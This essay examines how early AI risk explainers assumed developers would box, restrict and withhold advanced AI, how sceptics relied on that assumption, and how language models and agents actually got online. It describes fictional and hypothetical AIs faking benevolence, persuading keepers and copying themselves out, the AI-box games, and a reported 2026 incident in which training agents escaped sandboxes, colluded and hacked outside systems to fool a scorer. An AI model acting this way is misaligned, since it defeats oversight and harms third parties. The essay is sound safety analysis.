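# The assumption of cautious developers in AI risk explainers

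## What early explainers said developers would do

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Since the early 2000s, researchers and writers have often argued for taking that possibility seriously in explainers, which are articles, talks or lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) that introduce the case to newcomers and answer their usual objections. One such objection is that the people building the technology would surely test it somewhere safe first, and keep it there if it looked dangerous.

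Explainers from roughly 2002 to 2021 often described developers who took sensible precautions, and then argued that the precautions would fail. That description is a claim about how companies and laboratories behave. Companies now sell powerful AI systems, so anyone can compare the claim with what they did.

Three precautions recur in early explainers. *Isolation*, or boxing, means running an AI on a computer with no internet connection and only a few, supervised channels for communicating with people. *Restricted access* means letting only chosen people or organisations use it. *Refusal to release* means withholding the system, and anything that might carry it into the outside world, from customers and the public.

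The system that needs this care is usually a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a definition along these lines in 1998. Luke Muehlhauser borrowed it for the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and admitted that some of its words were vague. The FAQ's title refers to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still.

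The speed of that loop determines how much time developers have to be careful. The blogger Scott Alexander describes hypothetical timelines in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). In the slow one, fifty years pass between the first AI of average human intelligence and the first at Einstein's level, and people can spend those years testing and retesting what they have built. In a faster one, the same step takes one year, and superintelligence follows five years later.

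The FAQ format also affects how these texts describe developers. When Muehlhauser announced the first version of his FAQ on the discussion forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Singularity FAQ*, a commenter complained that he kept repeating himself. Muehlhauser replied that not everybody would read it from start to finish. Another commenter warned him that many readers would not know a computer could run the equivalent of neurons faster than a brain does, and he added a parenthesis explaining this. An FAQ answer has to work for someone who knows little about the subject and may read only that answer. Each answer therefore tends to describe developers in whatever way the objection requires, and the description can change from one question to the next.

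### A suggestion from the reader

Muehlhauser wrote his FAQ around 2011 for the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed MIRI, and the current text dates from 2013. The developers in it are unnamed and have no specified company or product. Muehlhauser calls them "AI designers", "creators" or "labs", and mentions them mostly when something is about to go wrong.

In question 4.3, an imagined reader suggests keeping the superintelligence in a box with no access to the internet. Muehlhauser adds that the machine would only answer questions and would have no motors with which to move itself or gather resources. He then gives MIRI's reasons for doubting that this would work in the long run. First, its creators would always be tempted to connect it to the internet, because a connection would make it better at whatever they built it to do. Second, a superintelligence would be better than anyone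 can imagine at persuading its keepers to let it out, and early role-playing experiments had not been reassuring. Third, once one superintelligence exists, Muehlhauser expects other labs or even independent programmers to build a second within "weeks or decades", then a third and a fourth, and nobody can hope to contain all of them.

Only persuasion depends on how good the machine is at influencing people. Temptation and the arrival of other labs are problems with the developers themselves, and would make it harder to keep even a much less clever machine in a box. A lab would feel the temptation even if it had no rivals.

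Competition in the ordinary sense comes up a chapter earlier, in question 3.3, on how an intelligence explosion might be dangerous. Muehlhauser's first worry about developers there is that even careful testing could mislead them, because a weak AI could serve almost any goal better by faking benevolence until it was powerful. Alternatively, he writes, economic and military competition might lead designers to try other ways of controlling AIs with bad motivations. As the AIs grew more sophisticated, this could end in "one risk too many".

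That is an early sketch of competitive pressure, the disadvantage a developer expects if it is more careful, and so slower or more restrictive, than its rivals. Muehlhauser gives it two sentences. Oddly, his designers keep their precautions under this pressure. He names no methods, but he seems to mean that they rely more on measures like confining the machine and supervising it, because they have no time to build one with the right goals.

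### A rule and an exception

In January 2015, Tim Urban published the second half of a long series on AI on his blog, Wait But Why (2015). In the middle he put a short story about developers who work in an office and face a deadline. The series reached the general readers that explainers are written for. In a notice titled *Wait But Why*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, Guan (2015) recommended the series as a "perfect primer for the layperson".

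The developer in the story is Robotica, a startup with 15 employees. It would hardly count today as a frontier developer, a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Its most promising product is Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that practises writing a one-line marketing note by hand. Turry improves by comparing each note with thousands of handwriting samples, and it has recently begun to get better at improving.

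In Urban's story, Robotica has a rule that no self-learning AI may connect to the internet, and every other AI company follows the same rule for safety reasons. Urban treats this isolation as ordinary industry practice, covering it in two sentences and naming no real company that had such a rule. The other precautions are missing. Robotica has no plan to withhold Turry or be selective about its users, and it intends to sell Turry to companies that send marketing mail as soon as the handwriting is good enough.

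One day the engineers ask Turry what would help. Usually it asks for more handwriting samples or more memory, but this time it asks for a large library of casual English, including slang. The staff could gather and upload the material by hand, which would be slow and less effective, or they could connect Turry to the internet. They know that competitors are rushing to build the same product. They connect it for an hour, telling themselves that Turry is far below human level, that such a short connection can't hurt, and that they can always disconnect it afterwards. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry is turning the planet into stacks of handwritten notes.

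Urban explains the events twice. In the first account, a small firm breaks a rule whose purpose it understands because rivals are close. The second account, from the machine's side, reveals that Turry was already superintelligent and hiding it when it made the request. It needed a few minutes online and expected some safeguard to be in the way, so it chose the request that would lead the team to say yes, through exactly the discussion they had. During its hour online, it copied the critical parts of its code to cloud servers, which made disconnecting it pointless. In this account, competition is one more part of the engineers' situation that Turry could exploit.

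A firmer team would also have failed to contain the machine. Urban calls any human attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable". If persuasion failed, the machine would find another way to send signals, perhaps by shifting its own electrons to produce waves, and he adds that a real superintelligence would think of something far better. Competition explains how the machine got out in this story, but without competitors it would still have escaped and killed everybody, only later.

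Still, outside the story, Wait But Why has more about racing than any of the other three texts. Urban lists governments, companies, militaries, science labs and black-market organisations, all working on AI, many in secret, and some needing so little capital that nobody could monitor them. They tend to be "racing ahead at top speed". In their haste, developers give the machine a crude goal to get it working and assume they can revise the goal later with safety in mind. Urban does not discuss the box here because he has already dismissed it.

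### Twenty careful teams

Alexander's FAQ, loosely adapted from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives two inconsistent pictures of developers. The first is in question 3.1.2, on how a superintelligence could use technology against people. Alexander notes that AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had an internet connection, and he asks why the first superintelligence shouldn't have one too. In his scenario, the developers have made no rule against it, and a virus fills the spare memory of every computer in the world with copies of the superintelligence.

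Alexander argues here from what a real developer did, which is rare in these four texts, and his example suggests a lack of caution. But it is weak evidence, because AlphaGo could only play Go. DeepMind had no safety reason to isolate it, so the connection is a poor guide to how the company would treat a system it feared. Alexander also gives an example of caution. When Google bought DeepMind for $400 million, two years before he wrote, DeepMind required Google to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale.

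The second developer appears in question 3.2, where the reader asks whether "sufficiently paranoid researchers" could do better. They could disconnect the machine, remove any speaker through which it might play hypnotic noises, and let only people trained in caution talk to it, following the example of the underground laboratory where the US Centers for Disease Control studies the latest superviruses. Alexander doubts that people could ever know whether such security was enough, but he grants it for the sake of argument and proposes an even stricter setup, an airtight chamber deep in a cave. This developer isolates the machine and restricts access to it about as strictly as anyone could.

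The *Superintelligence FAQ* calls the result "possibly safe but definitely useless". People build a superintelligence because they want something from it, such as a cure for cancer. If the keepers ask for a cure and get one, somebody has to mass-produce a chemical that the machine designed and inject it into millions of people, so the cave no longer keeps the machine from affecting the world. This is a better objection than the one about hypnotic noises because it assumes only that the machine's answers are useful and hard to check, not that the machine has exotic powers of persuasion.

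The keepers could also leave the machine unused in its cave, but Alexander argues that other teams would then build their own. He recalls that only about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, everybody had an equally strong chess program on a laptop. He imagines that the first twenty teams to build a superintelligence are responsible and lock theirs away with expert guards, but that the twenty-first is "a little less responsible" and the world ends up with a rogue superintelligence anyway.

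Alexander's argument relies on there being many developers who differ from one another, not on competition between them. He gives the twenty-first team no rival to beat and no investors to satisfy, so it isn't in a hurry. It is just somewhat careless, as at least one team will be if there are enough of them. Muehlhauser's point about hundreds of people building superintelligences for hundreds of purposes also needs many different developers, but doesn't need any of them to be under pressure. Alexander assumes a great deal of restraint from the twenty responsible teams, which stay responsible while everyone else catches up, even though their very expensive machines sit useless in caves.

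In question 5.2, Alexander considers whether developers can test a weak or human-level AI to make sure that it will behave once it is superintelligent. He answers that they can, but it might not work. Suppose they tell a human-level AI to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and the AI expects to become far more capable later. If it tries to seize more computers now, it will probably fail, its handlers will reprogram it, and it will never get very many digits. If it calculates quietly, the handlers may let it grow, after which it can take over the world's computers and get hundreds of trillions. Calculating quietly is therefore by far the better strategy for the AI. The handlers in this example are attentive and would correct the AI if it misbehaved, which gives it a reason to behave well in front of them.

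A test could mislead developers even without any deception. A human-level AI told to cure cancer has no better options than human doctors have, so it will do medical research. Developers will see this same behavior whether the AI's goals are sound or it would prefer some monstrous shortcut but lacks the means.

Alexander also considers what happens if control succeeds. In question 5.5, he supposes that Google builds a superintelligence that acts exactly as the company's chief executive would want. The chief executive could then take over the world, so restricting access to a few people is safe only if those people can be trusted.

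### A box that holds

In "The Tale of the Omega Team", the story that opens *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes a small, hand-picked team that takes over the world without a single security lapse. The magazine Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017).

The Omega Team is a group inside a technology company whose other employees consider it a harmless club of dreamers. The chief executive hand-picked its members for brilliance, ambition and idealism, so access is tightly restricted from the start. Their AI, Prometheus, is best at programming AI systems. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a corporate retreat.

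Tegmark describes the precautions in technical detail. Prometheus runs in an access-controlled room with no internet connection and learns from a local copy of much of the web. It can output only messages and documents, which go to a computer the team controls. The team also earns money from small programs written by Prometheus, which do paid online tasks on rented cloud computers. These programs run inside a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer, in this case one with no keyboard, loudspeakers or network. For a transcription job, the virtual machine takes in one audio file and outputs one text document. It then erases its whole memory and reinstalls the program, so that nothing inside can learn from one job to the next.

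The Omegas give up potential income to keep Prometheus contained. They decide against selling computer games, which look like the obvious business. They think that Prometheus could make a hit in 24 hours, that such a game might bring in $250 million in a week, and that a suite of new games every day would earn them $10 billion before long. A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it. A game needs full access to the player's hardware, so it cannot be confined, and the Omegas cannot fully understand what a complicated program from Prometheus would do once it was running on somebody's machine. The same reasoning rules out the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The team also refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly.

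No one in the other three texts turns down a product this deliberately. The Omegas give up little by doing so. They make animated films instead, reasoning that a film is easy to understand and cannot break out of confinement, and after three months they are taking in over $100 million a day. They have no close rivals and have told nobody what they have. Tegmark has imagined a developer under almost no competitive pressure, which leaves it free to be as careful as it likes.

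Rivals do influence the Omegas' decision to begin. In Nautilus' reprint, they compare themselves, more or less, to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, because they are sure that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will. Fear of competitors explains why careful people build something dangerous at all, but it has no visible effect on how carefully they build it.

Prometheus never escapes its box in the story. It gives excellent advice, which the team uses to acquire the world's media, then much of its industry, and eventually something close to a world government. All the danger in the story comes from the people outside the box. But Impett notes in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book for the *New Left Review*, that Tegmark insists Prometheus would escape sooner or later.

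Alexander's objection to the cave suggests one way it might. The Omegas are strict about the code Prometheus writes but relaxed about nearly everything else it makes. They build data centres from its minutely detailed blueprints. They give its research reports to human engineers, who use them to build better computer hardware, and then upgrade Prometheus with that hardware. One of the companies they secretly control is running trials of a new cancer drug.

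## What the assumption did in the argument

The developers in the early texts range from Urban's hurried startup to Tegmark's disciplined Omegas, yet all four authors think that superintelligence could end very badly. A conclusion that survives such different developers can't depend much on how careful they are. Writing the argument out in steps shows why. This version draws mostly on Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* and the one Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI:

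1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Nobody yet knows how to give such a machine goals that match what people want, and a near miss could be deadly.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and seek power, because survival and extra resources help with almost any goal.
4. If it could act on the world, people could not stop it.
5. Its developers will isolate it, restrict access to it and hold it back if it looks dangerous.
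6. A superintelligence will act on the world anyway, because it escapes, because people carry out its advice, or because a less careful team builds another.
7. So unless someone first learns how to give it the right goals, catastrophe is likely.

The conclusion still follows without step 5, the assumption that developers are careful. If the argument assumed the opposite, that developers put the machine online on its first day, step 6 would be easier to defend. Step 5 can therefore be read as a concession, a premise that the writer grants for argument's sake even though it makes the case harder to argue.

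On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares give two answers to the question *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* The first, "They won't", is what they expect to happen. The second, "It wouldn't work if they did", grants the box for the sake of argument. This second answer is the old one, and it makes the same point as Alexander's cancer cure. If the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and she helps it build things she doesn't understand, it can act physically through her. They recall that sceptics proposed the box some fifteen years earlier, so explainers were accepting their opponents' premise.

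But "developers will be careful" can also be a forecast of what developers will do. If that forecast is wrong, other parts of the early picture have to change, even though the conclusion in step 7 stays the same.

### Where caution was a forecast

The assumption raised how capable an AI had to be before it could do harm. An AI in a sealed room must first get out, by outwitting trained keepers or fooling the people who test it. Alexander says in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that a safely contained superintelligence can do little to resist reprogramming, so he worries about one clever enough to break containment. An AI that is already online needs only the ability to do the harm itself. Alexander gives an example that illustrates this, though he uses it for another purpose. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, became a multibillionaire by posting a design to a cryptography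 forum, and Alexander offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do. As far as anyone knows, Nakamoto was human, so a connected AI might need only the talents of one very good programmer.

The forecast also affects when the danger starts. In Alexander's slow timeline, computers match a village idiot in 2050, and people still have decades for testing. In that case, he says, planning now would be as silly as worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison he takes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. This assumes that people spend those decades testing. If companies instead give each machine customers and an email account as soon as it is useful, the village-idiot-level machine will already be in use in 2050, and slow progress will mean more years of exposure as well as more years of warning.

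The assumption also bears on the choice of what to work on. Alexander ends with four research problems: how a machine can prove that it will keep its goals when it rewrites itself, how programs can prove things about themselves at all, how to train a machine with rewards that it can't simply seize, and how it could learn human values. Muehlhauser's remedy in MIRI's FAQ is "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe after an intelligence explosion, and he names two institutes and a few individual researchers who work on it. Neither proposes anything for legislators or inspectors to do. That makes sense if developers will take every precaution they know of, because then they lack only knowledge.

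Another possible reason is Muehlhauser's argument that external constraints on a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, because they pit human designers against something much cleverer. Someone who believes that has little use for rules about confinement, whether or not companies would obey them. It is hard to tell how much the forecast shaped the choice of remedies, but it must have made companies' conduct easier to leave out.

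### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a powerful AI has a 0.1 chance of doing great harm if its developer confines it, and a 0.5 chance if anyone can use it. These figures are invented, and so are the others in this example. Write *c* for the chance that the developer confines it. The total chance of harm is

0.1*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*) = 0.5 − 0.4*c*.

If *c* is 0.9, the total is 0.09 + 0.05, or 0.14. If *c* is 0.1, the total is 0.01 + 0.45, or 0.46. Changing only the guess about the machine's developer more than triples the estimated risk.

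Even if confinement were certain, the risk would be 0.1. An explainer can therefore grant that *c* is 1 and still show that the risk deserves attention, but saying how large the risk is requires a real estimate of *c*. How much that estimate matters depends on the gap between 0.1 and 0.5. Urban thinks containment is laughable, so he ought to set those two figures nearly equal, in which case *c* hardly matters.

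The forecast has a bigger effect on which remedies look worthwhile:

| | Confinement likely (*c* = 0.9) | Confinement unlikely (*c* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm with no remedy | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Research halves the risk from confined AI | 0.095 | 0.455 |
| Research halves the risk from open access | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| A law makes confinement certain | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A law that forces developers to confine their systems gains only 0.04 if they would probably do so anyway, and 0.36 if they probably wouldn't. Research on confined AI gains slightly more than the law in the first case and almost nothing in the second. The table understates the value of MIRI's work, since giving machines the right goals would presumably reduce both kinds of risk. But it shows why somebody who expected developers to be careful might not think much about legislation.

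The example treats 0.1 and 0.5 as fixed, but people who use weak systems early will find faults in them, and developers may learn enough to make later systems safer. If those lessons cut the 0.5 to about 0.14, the world with careless developers would be no more dangerous than the careful one was. The example also counts a large fraud and the end of the world as the same "harm", although open access might well make a large fraud much more likely without much changing the chance that the world ends.

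It also has only one developer. If each of Alexander's twenty-one teams independently has a 0.9 chance of confining its machine, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^21, or about 0.11. Twenty-one fairly careful developers are then about as likely to confine all their machines as one careless developer is to confine its own.

### The sceptics' engineers

People who thought the danger overblown relied more on the assumption of careful developers than the explainers did. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it was overblown in his book *Enlightenment Now* and in an essay adapted from it for Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He criticizes, among others, the story of an AI that pursues a goal of making paperclips until it has turned everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker thinks such stories refute themselves. They require engineers gifted enough to design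 an all-powerful machine but "so moronic" that they would give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what somebody meant by a request. In reality, he writes, engineers develop AI in increments, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer.

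Pinker's argument rests on developers' competence, so it is harder to dismiss than an appeal to their good intentions. A carmaker fits brakes because a car without them is a bad car. He borrows a remark from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who himself warns about AI risk, that civil engineers call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down. Pinker pressed the point in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). There he says that even his food processor has a safety guard, and accuses Russell and others of imagining outlandish machines with no obvious safeguards and then announcing that machines must have safeguards.

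Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, put more weight on correcting mistakes. In a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved on LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he says that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent to have no way of adding new safeguards when it misbehaved. He does expect mistakes, and points out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him describing the process as "iterative refinement", in which getting things slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he compared the doomsday scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on it without a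 test flight. At a press event in Paris, he said that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023).

Together these points make a serious argument. AI improves in small steps, so its faults appear first in systems too weak to do much damage. Developers fix the faults because a faulty product is no use to them, and they stop if they find a fault they can't fix. Nobody builds a dangerous superintelligence, so nobody has to contain one or leave a useful machine idle in a cave. But the argument depends on developers' caution at almost every step, so that caution can't count as a concession. If developers are careless, this argument fails and the explainers' case gets stronger.

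Pinker and LeCun both make other arguments besides the one about cautious developers. Pinker denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea. LeCun expects that a second machine, designed solely to neutralise a rogue one, would beat it. Both could still make these arguments if developers turned out to be reckless, but they would then be defending a different and more speculative position.

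### What the critics answered

Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, complained in a long critique of Pinker's chapter that Pinker attacks "a small village of straw men" (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*). Russell said much the same in a podcast debate with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said Bostrom never thought paperclips a likely end for humanity, and used them to show how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-looking goals. Giving the machine more goals doesn't solve this, because any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave out something they care about. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, but plenty of people would object if a machine turned it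 orange with pink stripes.

Russell also doubted that testing could catch the faults Pinker expected it to catch. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a flaw in the arithmetic circuits, even though a chip only has to compute correctly. To test a superintelligence properly, engineers would have to cover all the ways it might use the world to reach its objective, which comes close to simulating the world. This is a good reply to the claim that tests will catch the fault, but it doesn't address the claim that engineers will run the tests.

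Russell also replied that nuclear engineers are careful partly because somebody asks what happens if the molten sodium in the pipes meets the water on the turbine side, and that people who warn about AI are doing the same job. If he is right, a sceptic who cites engineers' caution as a reason to ignore the warnings is relying on caution that the warnings help to produce. Pinker conceded that "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but he still found the scenarios too far-fetched for ordinary safety work. In March 2023, when AI chatbots were already in public use, the Marginal Revolution post *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted him calling the whole discussion unmoored from real AI and the history of technology.

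In the same debate, Russell's forecast was close to Pinker's. He said that if he had to bet, he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought there would probably be early warnings, and people would then either work out how to make the technology safe or very strongly restrict its further development. So in 2020 a prominent explainer was also counting on caution, but he expected it to follow a warning, and he seems to have had society in mind at least as much as engineers.

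The objection to LeCun was more awkward because it concerned his own employer. In the 2019 thread he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it unremarkable that bad side effects had emerged and Facebook had taken measures. Both are partly right, because the episode counts against the prediction that competent people won't deploy a badly chosen objective but supports the prediction that they will replace it later. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher in the thread, worried about the delay. He argued that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

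Bengio also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and unleash a dangerous AI. LeCun's view of engineers like himself hardly applied to Alexander's twenty-first team. Another participant, Richard Mallah, pointed out that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

By 2023 LeCun was stating his view more flatly. A comment under the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) quotes LeCun as saying that, at worst, nobody will find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". Another commenter pointed out that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". Anyone who believes the first should want ways to measure the danger and institutions that can slow development if the danger is large. The commenter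 thought the real disagreement was over how much warning developers would get, and how reliably a company like Meta, Facebook's parent, would stop. The AI researcher David Krueger, commenting on a debate that included LeCun, gave an economic reason for doubt. Safety from extinction is a common good, which benefits everybody no matter who provides it, so one should expect companies to supply too little.

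## Testing in isolation

Sceptics such as Pinker expected engineers to test a powerful machine before using it, and the early explainers often granted that engineers would do so somewhere it could do no harm. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry by Bloom and Multicore on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, lists several ways to do this. Developers could cut the AI off from every machine it might control, limit what goes in and out, wipe its memory at intervals, or put it in a virtual world where any bad intentions would show first.

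Developers could isolate a machine permanently, so that they can use it without trusting it, or for a few weeks, to find out whether they can trust it. The early explainers argued mostly against permanent isolation. The standard objection, which Alexander illustrates with a useless superintelligence in a cave, is that every useful thing a machine produces is also a way for it to influence the world.

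How much influence an isolated machine has depends on what it can output. A machine that may only answer yes or no can produce 2^20, or about a million, different sequences in 20 answers. That gives it little choice, and people pick the questions. A machine that designs a drug or writes ten thousand lines of code has far more room to do something its overseers don't notice. Developers can give up some usefulness for safety by choosing a kind of output between these extremes, but unfortunately people want the drugs and the code.

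A temporary test in isolation avoids most of this difficulty, because the developer only needs it to produce an assessment of the AI. But an AI that will operate online needs a test environment that resembles the internet. If the imitation is poor, the test reveals little about how the AI will behave on the real internet.

### Two hours with a gatekeeper

The early role-playing experiments that Muehlhauser described as not reassuring were a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. Some people he argued with were sure that no AI could talk them into letting it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, with the doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay a small sum if the gatekeeper didn't release him. He played against Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky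 refuses to explain how he persuaded them.

After the second game he wrote down rules. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or trick gatekeepers into typing a release by accident, because gatekeepers must freely decide to let the AI go. The rules also restrict gatekeepers, who must keep talking and decide alone. If they demand a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that they now have one, and if they want a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The AI player also supplies the result of every test the gatekeepers run.

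Bloom and Multicore count five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, who each won often but not always. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, played once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, then revised the rules. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In the discussion, one person planned to give every offer the same polite refusal and expected two boring hours. Another would tell a real AI that its idea sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask some clever people, neither of which the game's rules allow.

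Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. His opponents had approached him, the stakes were tiny, and outsiders can't judge arguments they haven't read. But a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years against something much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The games are a reason not to leave the decision to one person chatting with the AI, but they are poor evidence that an organisation would fail if it required several people to agree and let them take their time.

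One rule that looks odd today covers a gatekeeper who gives the AI an internet connection that can only request web pages. Yudkowsky didn't count this as a win for the AI, since the gatekeeper hadn't chosen to free it, but he gave the connection as an example of something a real AI "could obviously use to get loose".

### A world without red pills

The philosopher David Chalmers thought more highly of the box. In a 2009 talk he proposed a "leakproof singularity", an intelligence explosion that takes place entirely inside a simulation. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. In the film *The Matrix*, taking a red pill gets people out of a simulated world.

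When Chalmers published the idea in 2010, he conceded that a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the simulation to get anything from it, and whatever they observe affects them. Avoiding conversation with the machine isn't enough either, because if it has read human texts, it can work out how people think and then do whatever will make the observers let it out. Developers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, including any quirk of the simulated world that hinted at a designer. Chalmers wrote that even then, a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

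Chalmers still recommended the method for earlier and weaker systems. Developers could watch them in many different environments without giving them control over the real world. If the systems turned out badly, developers could leave them in the simulation and slow its clock. If they turned out well, developers could allow limited communication first, and later give them physical equipment and access to their own code. Chalmers expected this to require a lot of computing power. He also suspected that financial, intellectual or military competition would push developers to ignore such constraints, but he largely set the practical problems aside.

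Training language models broke Chalmers's rule about external input before anybody connected the models to anything, because their abilities come from enormous quantities of human writing. He wanted a test subject with no evidence that people exist, which this training made impossible. Developers could still have kept the trained models offline.

### How language models got online

In December 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only web browser. WebGPT could submit searches, follow links and scroll through pages. OpenAI connected it to the web to make its answers more accurate, which was the temptation Muehlhauser had described a decade earlier.

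On LessWrong, somebody asked whether OpenAI had just let an AI out of the box. One reply was that GPT-3 was nowhere near a general intelligence, so there was nothing to let out. WebGPT could also only request pages, which in theory changes nothing on the server. A commenter who had learned otherwise from bad experience pointed out that on many websites, following a link can log people out, delete files or ban users. WebGPT's web access was more or less the connection that Yudkowsky's rules had treated as an obvious way for an AI to escape. Another commenter concluded that the organisations likely to build powerful AI don't box their systems, and that anyone who discusses boxing should say so.

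The people who weren't worried about connecting GPT-3 were right, and they had much better grounds than Urban's engineers had with Turry. But "it is too weak to matter" only justifies connecting this particular model. Anyone who relies on that argument should also have some idea of how capable a model would have to be before its developer disconnected it. In practice, each new generation of products got more access.

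In the spring of 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT look things up on the live web, run code and use other companies' services, such as travel booking. The reasons were again practical, since a model has no information about events after its training, and a chatbot that can make a booking is more useful than one that can only describe it. Around the same time, an outside programmer released AutoGPT, a free program that has a language model list the steps toward a goal, carries them out with web searches and files, and feeds the results back in. People wanted it because it could keep going without someone typing each instruction. AutoGPT also made isolation harder in a way that the early texts had hardly considered, because once OpenAI sold access to its model, a customer could connect the model to the web and other tools even if OpenAI had not.

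Companies then sold such *agents*, AI models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, as separate products. Some write and run code on a programmer's computer. In 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, launched one for the web browser Chrome. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that users could let Claude manage their calendars, draft replies to email and handle expense reports. Because of security concerns, Anthropic started with 1,000 subscribers, who paid $100 to $200 a month, and put everyone else on a waiting list. This limited the number of users, but each of them still had an AI connected to the internet, because an assistant can't answer email in isolation.

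### Tests that leaked in 2026

Developers did keep one form of isolation, the *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment meant to stop software inside it from affecting anything outside. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran some of its training and tests in sandboxes with no internet access. These sandboxes were not completely sealed, because OpenAI gave agents a way to install other people's software, which they often need for their work.

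In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training began to exchange messages when they should have been isolated from each other, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but nobody made sure that the staff who later handled the problem understood what those signs meant. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by July 8, and agents regained internet access that day.

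OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what happened next. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 found an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

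Many of these agents had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and much less to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the right strings, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

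The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for its messaging system. They then returned to OpenAI's network and, by July 19, had full administrative control of a research cluster. An alarm finally went off that day. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that the models hacked four other organisations. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

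The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into real outside systems during hacking tests built by the same partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it online. Anthropic found three cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and a fourth in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

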